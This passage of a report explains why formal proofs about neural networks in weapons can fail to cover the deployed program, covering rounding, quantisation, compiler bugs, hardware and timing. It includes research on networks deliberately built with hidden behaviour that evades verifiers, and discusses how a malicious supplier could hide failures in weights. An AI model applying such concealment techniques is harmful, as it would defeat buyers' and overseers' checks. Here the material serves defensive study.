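Szász and colleagues targeted the deployed program instead. They started with a network that recognises handwritten digits and made five altered versions with hidden behaviour, which depends on the precision of the arithmetic in two versions and on the order of addition in the other three. One version that responds to precision labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. One that responds to the order of addition scored 98.11% when a GPU processed the images in batches of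 ten, and 0.11% when the same GPU, running the same software library, processed them one at a time.

They then ran ten verifier configurations, including β-CROWN, on these networks, using 100 test images. β-CROWN's method is now part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition.

| Network's hidden behaviour depends on | Configurations that detected it | Did it appear in the environments tested? |
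|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 | Yes |
| Order of addition, easy version | 10 of 10 | Yes, in 5 of 8 |
| Order of addition, medium version | 4 of 10 | Yes, in 1 of 8 |
| Order of addition, hard version | 0 of 10 | No |

Every configuration therefore missed at least two networks. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the medium version to luck, since nothing in those methods guarantees them. The last row is weaker evidence than the first, because the hidden behaviour never appeared on a real machine. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, since it's very hard to know which orders of operations a complicated system might use. Their argument seems right for a network that will run on many kinds of machine, but less compelling for one that will run on a single known processor.

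These experiments show that a program can fail badly even when the proof about its network is valid. But every network they used was designed to fail this way, so the results can't be used to estimate how often rounding undermines a proof about an ordinary network.

### What happens to ordinary networks

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides the best evidence on that question. The paper concerns a fast way to prove local robustness using a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly a function can change. If the image changes by a distance d, the winning score's lead over any rival changes by at most L × d. So if the lead at the original image is more than L × ε, no image within distance ε can get a different label.

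Murray tested a certifier that used this rule. The certifier did its own arithmetic in exact fractions, and its developers had formally verified its code, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. The three networks tested run in 32-bit arithmetic and recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), respectively.

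There were false certificates for all three networks. However, the changes to the image were at least 70,000 times smaller than those for which people normally want a guarantee, and the starting images were specially constructed to be close to the point where the label switches. Murray then searched within the standard distances of the ordinary test images that the certifier had passed, and found no image that the network labeled differently.

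Finally, Murray altered the weights to make the rounding errors much larger, by a factor of about a million for the MNIST network. The altered MNIST network still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the other two networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard distance ε | False certificates found, normal weights | False certificates found, altered weights |
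|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 of 9,549 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

The search can miss false certificates, so all of these counts, including the zeros, are minimums. The zeros are believable because rounding errors in a normally trained network are tiny and most images pass the check by a wide margin. Still, the certifier never checked the rounding errors. It issued the same certificates for the MNIST network before and after the alteration, and could not distinguish the two versions.

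### Adding an allowance for rounding

It would be convenient to fix the problem by using a larger L, but no value is large enough. Rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount however close together two images are, so the rounded network has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray's solution is to keep the exact network's constant and add separate allowances for rounding. The check becomes

lead > L × ε + E₁ + E₂.

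E₁ bounds how far rounding can shift the lead at the original image, and E₂ bounds the shift at any other image within ε. The proof needs both because it goes from the rounded lead to the exact lead at the original image, uses L to bound the exact lead at the other image, and then goes from that exact lead to the rounded lead at the same image.

If the winning score leads by 2.00 and L × ε is 1.95, the old check passes. But if E₁ and E₂ are each 0.03, the lead must exceed 2.01, so the new check fails.

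The allowances come from a classical result about sums. If a neuron adds n products and each operation has a relative rounding error of at most u, the total error is at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a tiny term for numbers close to zero. For 32-bit arithmetic, u is 2^−24, or about 0.00000006. The limit depends on the size of the numbers being added, so large numbers that cancel can leave a small total with a large error. For 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 in 64-bit arithmetic, a result of this kind allows an error of about 4, and the actual error was 1.

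This limit holds for every order of addition, so there is no need to search for the worst one. Murray's calculation then goes through the network layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error it receives by a limited factor and adds rounding error of its own. The certifier also checks at every layer that no number can become too large for the format.

The new check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. It issued no certificates for the three altered networks at the standard distances. A buyer who used it would at least notice that something was wrong, since a network with 98% accuracy and no provable images is suspicious.

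The allowances also eliminate some sound certificates. The table gives the share of test images that each version of the check could certify. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and used the measurements to reduce the allowances.

| Task | No allowance | With allowances | With measured allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
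| Fashion MNIST clothing | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| Particle physics data | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Letters and digits, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Letters and digits, 47 classes | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

CIFAR-10 loses 27.2 percentage points, far more than any other task. The 62-class network has the same design and loses only 1.2 points, so network size isn't the reason. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the image, while the exact part of the check grows with ε. CIFAR-10 images are large relative to the small changes they have to withstand, so the rounding allowances take up more of the lead. Seeker images might resemble CIFAR-10 more than handwritten digits in this respect, but nobody appears to have measured it.

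An older verifier, ERAN, can also allow for floating-point rounding, but it generally loses more certified answers than Murray's method when it does. Murray compared the share of correct and certified answers that each tool kept in 32-bit arithmetic. ERAN, run with a setting chosen to favour it, kept 99.6% on MNIST but between 1.3% and 70% on four other tasks. Murray's method, with measured allowances for rounding, kept 76.6% on CIFAR-10 and at least 98.3% on the other four.

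Neither tool could certify anything in 16-bit arithmetic. With 3,072 inputs, as in the CIFAR-10 network, the factor (1 + u)^n − 1 is about 3.5 at that precision, so the possible error exceeds the sum. This limits the method's use on processors that save power by working with fewer bits. Some chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, and Murray suggests that modelling this would make useful certificates achievable.

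Some steps between the theorem and the certificate also remain unproved. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has checked the main theory, although the Rocq version of the error analysis covers only one order of addition. The certifier that produced the results is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, and nobody has proved that it follows the theory. Murray audited it, and its exact-arithmetic part gave the same answers as the formally verified certifier on the three image networks. Two AI systems, Claude Code and ChatGPT, helped write both the proofs and the program. This matters little for the proofs, because Rocq checks every step, but the Python code has no such safeguard.

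The experiments also avoided TensorFlow, a common library for running networks, because it replaces the smallest 32-bit numbers with zero. Murray has extended the theory to cover this, but Rocq hasn't checked the extension. The theory does not yet cover specialised chips or programs that merge several operations into one.

### Negligible or serious?

For an honest developer working in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding looks like one of the smaller threats to a proof. Murray's three normal networks support this, and so does a side result from Manino and colleagues. They translated networks from the verifiers' competition into ordinary 32-bit code, re-ran the known counterexamples, and reproduced a violation for 206 of 208 properties. A 40 m error in a drone's satellite position is a much bigger problem than a rounding error in the last digit of a sum.

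This may not hold for weapons. The evidence comes from small networks, mostly image classifiers, and no experiment ran a network in a closed loop. The errors also grow quickly as the number of bits falls. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray's specially built counterexamples needed changes between 0.0004 and 0.009. The largest of these is only about 16 times smaller than the standard distance for CIFAR-10, compared with 70,000 times in 32-bit arithmetic.

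The problem is much more serious if the buyer doesn't trust whoever supplied the weights, because a malicious supplier could deliver a network that has high test accuracy and a valid proof but still fails on the weapon. The supplier would need to know something about the processor and software, but a weapons contractor normally would, and might have chosen both.

An attacker who controls the weights usually doesn't need to exploit rounding. Most robustness proofs cover only small regions around chosen images, so the attacker could hide bad behaviour anywhere else, where no verifier would check. Exploiting rounding becomes attractive when the proof covers every input the network will receive, as it might for a steering network with five inputs. Such attacks are therefore most useful against the strongest proofs. Since allowances for rounding have so little downside on most of Murray's 32-bit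 networks, a buyer has little reason to accept a proof without them.

### Checking the code itself

Another approach is to verify the program that runs rather than the network in exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues note that errors in converting between types of number have caused serious accidents in conventional software, such as the loss of a $370 million rocket and the deaths of military personnel due to a faulty air-defence missile.

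One study tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code in C, ranging from single functions to whole networks. The researchers had established the right answers in advance for most of them. On average, the tools gave the right answer in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%. In the rest, they ran out of time or memory, or gave up. CBMC gave the most right answers, 371, but it also reported 121 faults that didn't exist. ESBMC gave 162 right answers and no wrong ones.

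The eight tools succeeded mostly on single functions and layers. On whole networks, their average success rate was below 10% in every category. One category contains 35 properties of small networks, some from a ground collision avoidance system for the F-16 fighter, and no tool settled any of these properties.

The 2025 version of ESBMC raised its score to 231 but made ten mistakes, and the 2026 version made none but scored only 114. Even a perfect tool of this kind would analyse the source code, not the processor instructions that a compiler produces from it.

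### Networks that use integers

Small processors often avoid most floating-point arithmetic. Quantisation replaces a network's weights and intermediate values with small integers, typically of 8 bits, to save memory and computing time. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) gives the example of Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, a car computer designed to run 8-bit networks. The same savings would be attractive in a small drone or munition.

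Each layer of such a network does three things:

1. It multiplies integer inputs by integer weights and adds up the products.
2. It divides the total by a power of two and rounds the result to an integer.
3. It replaces anything below zero with zero, and anything above the largest allowed value with that value.

The first step involves no rounding, so the order of addition makes no difference as long as the total fits in the available bits. The product of an 8-bit weight and an 8-bit value is at most 32,640 in size, and a 32-bit total has room for more than 65,000 such products. *GPU-Initiated Discrete Simulated Bifurcation* (2026), which concerns an optimisation program rather than a neural network, similarly proves that its integer sums are exact for up to 2,048 variables. A GPU and an ordinary processor therefore get identical results if they carry out the remaining steps with the same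 rounding and in the same order.

Using integers removes the uncertainty about what the processor will compute, but it also makes the deployed network differ more from the original. Henzinger and colleagues stress that a proof about one numerical version of a network doesn't carry over to another. In earlier work, two of them and a colleague built a network that satisfies or violates a property depending on the number of bits, and saw the same effect in networks used in practice.

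One response is to bound the difference between the exact and rounded outputs. In the two-neuron network from the first worked example, the output is the second neuron minus the first, and it is at least 1 for inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose a processor rounds each neuron's value to the nearest multiple of 0.25. Each value then changes by at most 0.125, so the output changes by at most 0.25 and stays at or above 0.75. This still meets the original requirement that the output be at least 0.5, but a requirement that it be at least 1 would need a new proof. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, as a promising way to achieve practical soundness because its rounding error has a known limit.

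*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* calculates such limits for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. It passes a set of inputs through the original network and the integer version separately, then bounds the difference between their outputs. For the two smallest input regions tested, its more precise method was much faster than an earlier tool and produced limits that were 70–85% narrower on average. On larger regions, the earlier tool's limits were narrower.

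Engineers can also verify the integer network directly, bit by bit. Henzinger and colleagues (2020) made this up to a thousand times faster than existing tools, but they also proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard, and such problems are thought to be harder than verifying an exact network, which is NP-complete. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that the extra difficulty comes from the richer language the 2020 paper allowed for writing properties, and not, as many readers concluded, from the use of integers. For properties made of ordinary linear bounds, and a fixed number format, verifying an integer network is also NP-complete.

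Verifiers have not performed equally well on exact and rounded arithmetic, even though the two problems are equally hard in theory. The fastest verifiers rely on a ReLU being made of two straight lines. In an 8-bit network, rounding turns the sloping line into a staircase with up to 255 steps, and a tool that computes an exact answer may have to consider each step for every neuron.

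## What else can differ between the verified network and the program on the weapon?

Rounding is only one cause of the implementation gap. After training a network, developers usually pass it through several programs so that it can run on a small processor, and each program rewrites it. A proof about an earlier version covers a later one only if every rewrite in between preserved the proven property.

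| Step | What happens | What the proof then assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Training file | Developers save the weights from a training library such as PyTorch | The verifier analysed these weights, and the weapon prepares its inputs the same way |
| Exchange format | An exporter rewrites the network as a list of standard operations, usually in ONNX | Each standard operation does what the original one did |
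| Optimiser | A program merges, reorders or removes operations to save time | The new list computes the same function |
| Reduced precision | A converter replaces weights and intermediate values with small integers | The property holds despite the change in almost every number |
| Machine code | A compiler turns the operations into processor instructions | The instructions carry out those operations and no others |
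| Processor | A chip runs the instructions alongside other programs | The chip works as specified, finishes in time, and keeps its memory intact |

The tools in the annual verification competition read ONNX files, so their proofs are about the network in the second row, and everything below that row is an assumption. Input preparation is easy to forget because it happens outside the network. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, a study of networks on processors for cars and small devices, Shin (2026) found that a different way of resizing and cropping images changed a classifier's accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, while converting the same classifier to 8-bit integers lowered it by only 0.12 points.

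### What conversion does to the answers

In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) tested the differences listed in the middle rows of the table on four image classifiers and a network that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. Rane converted the networks with four common tools, using their documented settings, and compared every answer with the original network's on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences.

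None of the 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit arithmetic changed an answer, which is good evidence that changing the format and optimising the network are usually harmless. But the scores behind the answers moved by up to 0.0045, so a proof with a smaller margin is not guaranteed to hold for the converted network. Default settings can also make the program differ from the verified network. TensorRT, one of the four tools, multiplies in a shorter number format by default, which changed nine of one network's answers. Developers can turn this off.

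Converting to 8-bit integers had a much larger effect. The table shows some of Rane's results.

| Network | Converter | Answers changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 |
| DeiT tiny | LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 |
| MobileNetV3 | ExecuTorch | 10.19% | −2.57 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ONNX Runtime | 72.93% | −59.69 |
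| EfficientNet-B0 | TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 |

Any accuracy test would catch the last two, but the first three are harder to notice. In the first row, the conversion corrected 102 of the original network's mistakes and introduced 114 new ones, which nearly cancel out. About a hundred other answers changed from one wrong label to another.

The result also depends on which sample images the converter uses to set its scales. Rane built the same 8-bit ResNet-50 twice, using a different set of 256 images each time, and the two versions classified 3.44% of the test images differently. A certificate that lists only the network and the converter therefore doesn't identify the program.

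Where accuracy held up, conversion mostly changed close calls. For DeiT, 84% of the answers LiteRT changed were for the tenth of images where the original network's top label had the smallest lead. A good conversion is probably less likely to undermine a proof with a wide margin, but the same isn't true of bad conversions, which changed confident answers too. It's hard to predict which conversions will be good. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026), an 8-bit version of another ResNet-50 classifier lost 6.5 percentage points of accuracy, while two other designs lost only one or two.

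The networks in these studies all choose labels. A steering network instead outputs a number, which conversion will almost always shift slightly. Whether the shift matters depends on how much error the closed-loop proof allows, and none of these studies tested that.

### Bugs in the tools

Those changes happened with tools that worked as documented, but converters and compilers also have bugs. Rane ran into five, two of which let the conversion finish normally and caused an error only when the device tried to load the network. Such bugs are fairly safe, provided somebody loads the network before the weapon reaches the field, but a tool that silently produces wrong answers is more dangerous.

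Researchers have found many such bugs. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) examined 296 high-priority reports about PyTorch from the year to April 2025. The compiler accounted for 138 of them, and wrong outputs were the second most common symptom. An earlier survey of deep-learning compilers found that 151 of 575 bugs led to wrong outputs. The step that imports a network into a compiler also has bugs. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026) analysed 123 of these and then found 23 more in later releases, and developers have confirmed 15 of the new ones.

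*Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) describes a program that generates unusual networks to provoke faults. The program found 25 new bugs in three widely used tools, and 10 of these bugs made the compiled network give wrong results. All six bugs it found in ONNX Runtime were in the optimiser.

One of the PyTorch bugs involves softmax, a function that turns a network's scores into shares that add up to 1. The compiler replaced a program's sum of these shares with the constant 1, which is correct in exact arithmetic. On a real processor, rounding error can leave the sum just below 1. The program then rounded the sum down to a whole number, so the uncompiled version could return 0 where the compiled version returns 1. The bug would break a proof about the program that accounts for rounding error, but not one about the network in exact arithmetic,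 because the compiled version gives the exact answer.

These counts don't show how often an ordinary network is translated incorrectly, because bug hunters look for strange cases. Rane's 34 clean conversions suggest that plain networks at full precision rarely trigger translation bugs, but a weapons developer still has to show that a particular network was translated correctly.

### One file on several processors

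An 8-bit network can give different answers on different processors, even though adding integers involves no rounding. Shin ran one ResNet-50 file on several processors and compared their answers on 1,000 images. With 32-bit numbers, every pair of processors that Shin compared agreed on all 1,000. With 8-bit integers, two processors agreed on all 1,000 if they used the same software routine for integer arithmetic, but on only 958 to 965 if they didn't. The routines differ in how they scale down and round each layer's totals. One suggested fix is to use only powers of two as scales, but when Shin tried this on one pair of processors, agreement fell from 958 to between 869 and 919.

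The chip may matter less than the software. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) compared two ARM processors that use different instructions for the same integer sums and found results identical to the last bit for two networks, with 500 images each. But *MLVC* (2026) reports that an 8-bit network in a video compression system gave different outputs across most combinations of Apple, Intel and Qualcomm devices, although the system's developers had expected it to behave identically.

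This creates a problem for systems that run the same network on two computers and compare the answers. Engineers often choose different processors on purpose, so that one design fault can't affect both. According to Shin's figures, such a pair could disagree on about 4% of images even when both are working correctly. A proof about the 8-bit network would also need to state which rounding routine it assumes.

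Shin's worst case came from a Qualcomm accelerator, a chip that specialises in running neural networks. The accelerator discarded the scales in the file, and the network's accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% with no error message. Qualcomm's own conversion tool brought it back to 73.5%. A compiler from another manufacturer, DEEPX, rejected the same kind of file with an error, which is much safer. Anyone who tested the finished device would notice an accuracy of 0.5%, so this failure mainly threatens developers who do all their testing earlier.

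### Late answers

Most proofs about a network alone do not cover timing, so a correct output can still come too late. The braking drone, for example, crossed the boundary when its delay was longer than the proof assumed.

Developers often choose 8-bit integers for speed, but Shin found that they slowed the network down on two of four ordinary processors. On one small ARM chip, the time per image rose from 0.68 s to 1.12 s. Both processors that ran the network more slowly lacked a single instruction that multiplies and adds small integers.

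Small configuration errors can have larger effects. In one of Shin's tests, the software couldn't find a library file and, without warning, ran the network on the main processor instead of the graphics chip. Each image then took 11.83 ms instead of 0.41 ms. In another, a compiler left most of an object detector on the main processor because the accelerator could not run it accurately, and each image took 1.04 s. If waiting for such a detector increased the braking drone's delay from 0.2 s to 1.04 s, the drone would travel another 25 m before it began to brake.

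Counting arithmetic operations isn't a reliable way to estimate running time either. For one detector, the accelerator took 9 ms to compute the result and almost 22 ms to send it to the main processor.

Shin's timings come from one unit of each device, and most are medians, which half of all runs exceed. A proof needs the worst-case time, which timing analysis estimates either by measuring many runs and adding a margin or by calculating the longest path through the program on a model of the processor. Plain feed-forward networks are well suited to this analysis because they carry out nearly the same operations for every input. But the calculation assumes that the processor model is right, that other programs don't compete for the same memory, and that the chip doesn't slow down when it gets hot.

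### Flipped bits

Radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and heat and ageing make errors more likely. A flipped bit in a stored weight produces a slightly different network, which nobody has verified. Researchers study these errors by fault injection, flipping bits on purpose and recording what changes.

The two-neuron network from the first worked example is small enough to check the effect of every single-bit flip by hand. Its neurons use four stored numbers (2, −1, 1 and 1), which take up 128 bits in 32-bit arithmetic. The proved property was that the output is at least 0.5 for every input from 0 to 1, and 30 of the 128 possible flips break it. For example, if the sign of the second neuron's weight flips, x + 1 becomes 1 − x, and the output for an input of 1 drops from 1 to −1. Of the 30 harmful flips, 29 are in the 36 bits that store signs and exponents, and only one is in the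 92 bits that store digits.

A real network has far more weights, and most of them have little influence on any one output, so the share of harmful flips should be much smaller. A single flip can still be drastic, because changing the top exponent bit turns a floating-point weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Integer weights limit the damage, though flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight still changes it by 128 steps.

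Error-correcting memory typically stores eight extra bits with every 64, which is enough to repair any single flipped bit and detect any two. It cannot be relied on to catch larger bursts of errors, or errors inside the processor while it is calculating. Developers can also have the weapon recompute a checksum of the network's weights at intervals. This detects damaged weights but not damaged intermediate results, and the weapon may act on a bad output before the next check.

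### The Patriot at Dhahran

The best-known weapon failure caused by arithmetic did not involve a neural network. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air-defence battery assigned to protect the area never fired at the Scud. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's software.

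The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer had to convert that count into seconds using only 24 bits. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals, so the conversion lost about 0.000000095 s per tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the loss came to 0.3433 s. The radar searched for the missile in a limited area, called the range gate, and the error shifted that area away from the target.

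| Hours of continuous running | Clock error | Approximate shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

After about 20 hours of running, the gate had shifted by half and the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The Army already knew about the problem. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours, which was enough to calculate the 20-hour limit. According to GAO, Army officials didn't calculate it because they assumed other users weren't running their systems for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but didn't specify how many hours. Restarting the system took 60 to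 90 seconds and would have reset the clock.

GAO found that the corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times (1991), citing Army documents, reported that it reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February but nobody installed it in the battery's computer until after the attack. Both accounts can be true, since the software still had to travel within the country.

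No one had proved anything about the Patriot's software, but the case is still relevant to neural networks because the fault arose in converting an exact quantity to a number in a register. A proof that treated time as exact could have been valid, and the battery would still have missed the Scud. The Patriot's designers expected it to face aircraft in Europe and to stay in one place for only a few hours, and under those conditions the error was small. The crews at Dhahran needed that assumption stated as a numerical limit, such as "restart at least every 20 hours", and preferably with a much shorter interval.

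The program on a weapon can also change quickly. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the war, and each installation took the system out of action for at least an hour or two.

### Carrying the proof down to the machine

One way to close part of the gap is to prove that the compiler is correct for any program it receives. CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, has a computer-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C source specifies. The proof doesn't cover the tools that turn assembly code into the final file, and CompCert doesn't produce code for the graphics chips and accelerators that run most large networks.

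Another way is to leave the compiler unverified and check each translation. This is often easier, because the checker handles only one program at a time. For seL4, the verified operating system kernel, automatic tools prove that the compiled kernel matches its C code. Its developers no longer have to trust the compiler, but they must trust the checking tools and use the right compiler settings.

Developers can also generate C code from a network and verify that code, which removes the assumptions about the exporter and the optimiser. The result still depends on the compiler and the chip. This approach is realistic only for small networks, because the tests of software verifiers showed that current tools fail on most whole networks.

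When a proof isn't feasible, a well-designed test can catch many bad conversions. Rane's test uses the 200 inputs on which the original network came closest to giving a different answer. If the converted network answers any of them differently, the developer investigates. The test caught all 46 conversions that had changed at least 0.5% of answers in the full comparison, and it raised no false alarms on the exact ones. Using close calls makes the test more sensitive. One 8-bit version of ResNet-50 changed 51 of the 200 selected answers, compared with 10 of 200 chosen at random. Passing such a test is only evidence that a conversion is sound, because the test could miss a fault that affected only confident answers or one that somebody had hidden on purpose.

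The last remedy is to compare the file on the weapon with the verified file, using a cryptographic hash. This is a short number calculated from a file, and in practice two different files never have the same one. The comparison is easy and reliable, but its usefulness depends on which file the proof was about. If the developer verified an ONNX file and then installed an 8-bit version, the hashes will differ even if nothing went wrong. They can match only if the proof is about the final file, or if somebody has recorded the hash at the end of a chain of checked conversions. Comparing hashes also doesn't check the software and hardware that run the file. In Shin's tests, the file was intact both when the missing library slowed the network down and when the accelerator discarded the network's scales.

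### How seL4 discloses its assumptions

Each remedy leaves something assumed, so a buyer needs to know what remains. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a good model of how to disclose this. It lists the following assumptions in plain language:

- About 340 lines of handwritten assembly code (in the ARM version) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the system are correct.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions.
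- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly.
- No device other than the processor and its memory manager writes to memory directly, or any that does behaves properly.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which they could. The developers state that this one is false, since the model leaves out timing, so the proof covers only the channels in the model.

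The page also says that one part of the proof, about how the kernel uses its own memory, is weaker because readers have to trust that the developers identified all the necessary conditions. It also says that the proof's predictions don't apply if a cosmic ray changes the memory. According to seL4's documentation, some properties hold only for certain processors and configurations, so a buyer has to check that they hold for the installed version.

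The assumption about memory matters particularly for weapons with neural networks because graphics chips and accelerators usually read and write memory directly. A drone that ran its network on one would need separate evidence that the chip and its driver can't overwrite the kernel. A proof about seL4 also covers only the kernel, so a faulty network could run on it without violating any of the proved properties.

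A supplier could publish a similar list for a steering network, and most of it would fit on one page. The list might give the hash of the final file, the converter's version and settings, the processor and its rounding routine, the longest permitted delay, the maximum hours between restarts, and the temperature range.

### The aviation standard

In civil aviation, two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing rules for this step. Their joint committee has been developing a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control (ED-324 at EUROCAE, ARP6983 at SAE) since 2019. The committee's page on the EUROCAE website, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Three supporting documents are due in mid-2027.

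The standard's schedule has already slipped. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gave June 2026 as the target. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and a second was planned for March 2026. EUROCAE (2025) ran a public consultation that August and September. The delay matters to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which wants the standard to support its own rules on AI. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not responded to them by September.

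The draft addresses the gap between the trained network and the installed one. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that developers will have to show that the trained model keeps its performance when they map it onto the actual software and hardware. They can't show this by checking each part separately, so they have to assess the model again after integration. The usual measure of thorough software testing, the share of the code that the tests have run, doesn't help because a single input can run all of a network's code.

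The first edition will cover only part of what a weapon might need. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety, and the first edition covers nothing above level C. That would normally exclude an aircraft's primary flight controls. It also covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change after installation. The committee left reinforcement learning, which the developers of the learned interceptors used, for a second edition. It also left out information security, so the first edition won't deal with a supplier who tampers with the weights. And because the standard is civil, it would bind a weapons developer only if a military authority or a contract adopted it.

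According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has the more basic concern that the standard focuses on the development process instead of the program developers deploy. The agency expects developers to set measurable requirements for each system, such as for its expected error and sensitivity to small input changes, and to provide evidence that the deployed system meets them.

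## Can anyone tell whether the assumptions hold, before or during a mission?

Engineers can check some of a proof's assumptions before launch, and the weapon's instruments can check others in flight. The rest concern things that nothing on board can observe. The table gives examples, mostly from the braking drone and the interceptor described earlier.

| Who can check, and when | Assumption | How |
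|---|---|---|
| Engineers, before launch | The weapon carries the program that the proof is about | Compare the hashes of the two files |
| Engineers, before launch | The drone can brake at 6 m/s² | Test it with the same load |
| The weapon, in flight | The drone flies at 30 m/s or less | Measure the speed |
| The weapon, in flight | The receiver has a satellite signal | Check whether it can fix a position |
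| Nobody on board | The satellite signal is genuine | Needs a second source of position |
| Nobody on board | The target can't turn harder than 4 g | Only a harder turn would reveal the error |

Assumptions can move between these groups. A camera that compares the ground with stored pictures could detect a false satellite position in flight, at least in clear weather. Conversely, brakes that passed a test in the morning may ice up by evening.

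The survey *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* treats an assumption as the link between a guarantee about a model and one about a real machine in a real environment, so checking it may require information about both. For example, testing the assumption that images in flight follow the same distribution as the training images requires images from both flight and training.

The survey also labelled the assumptions that researchers state. About 54% of the labels concern modelling, only 8.5% concern sensing and perception, and less than 6% concern faults and tampering. The last figure is low partly because the survey left out security research, but the assumptions an enemy is most likely to break are still among those that researchers state least often.

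### Comparing a new environment with the old one

Before a mission, the hardest question is often whether the destination resembles the place where the developers collected their data. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a way to put a number on this. The munitions directorate of the US Air Force Research Laboratory funded part of the work, although neither case study involves a weapon. The method has three steps:

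1. Build a model from data. Divide the system's possible states into small tiles and record what the perception system reports in each. If it makes a certain error in 60 of 200 tries, the model doesn't record a probability of 30%. It records a range, say 20% to 40%, to allow for luck in the sample.
2. Prove a bound. A program called a model checker finds the worst combination of probabilities within those ranges and calculates the chance of failure, β.
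3. Compare the new environment. Collect fresh data there, work out which error probabilities are plausible, and calculate the chance that they fall within the model's ranges.

In the original environment, the guarantee is

Pr[ Pr(a run is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the accepted risk that the original data were misleading and the true probabilities lie outside the ranges. In the new environment, the guarantee has the same form, with γ in place of α:

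Pr[ Pr(a run is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ.

The inner probability describes random variation between runs, and the outer one describes whether the model fits the new environment. If β is 0.1 and γ is 0.3, a user can be 70% confident that at least 90% of runs are safe. The remaining 30% covers cases where the model doesn't fit, for which the proof guarantees nothing. The guaranteed minimum for the overall chance of a safe run is therefore 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%.

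The first case study simulates an agent that must come within 2 units of a waypoint without hitting a barrier. It knows its own position but has only noisy estimates of where the waypoint is. With 576 tiles and 200 estimates for each, Peper and colleagues proved a success rate of at least 69% from the far corner and 84% from a point much closer. They then collected 1,000 runs in each of several environments. In four data sets from the original environment, every run succeeded and confidence in the model's fit was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments with a constant error added to the estimates, success rates ranged from 2.5% to 50.5%, and confidence in the fit was 0% every time.

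The method separated the two groups perfectly, but the test was fairly easy. The smallest added error was 2.45 units, more than the radius that counted as success. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller errors because they couldn't conclusively label those environments as inside or outside the model. A commander would probably need the most help with these borderline cases.

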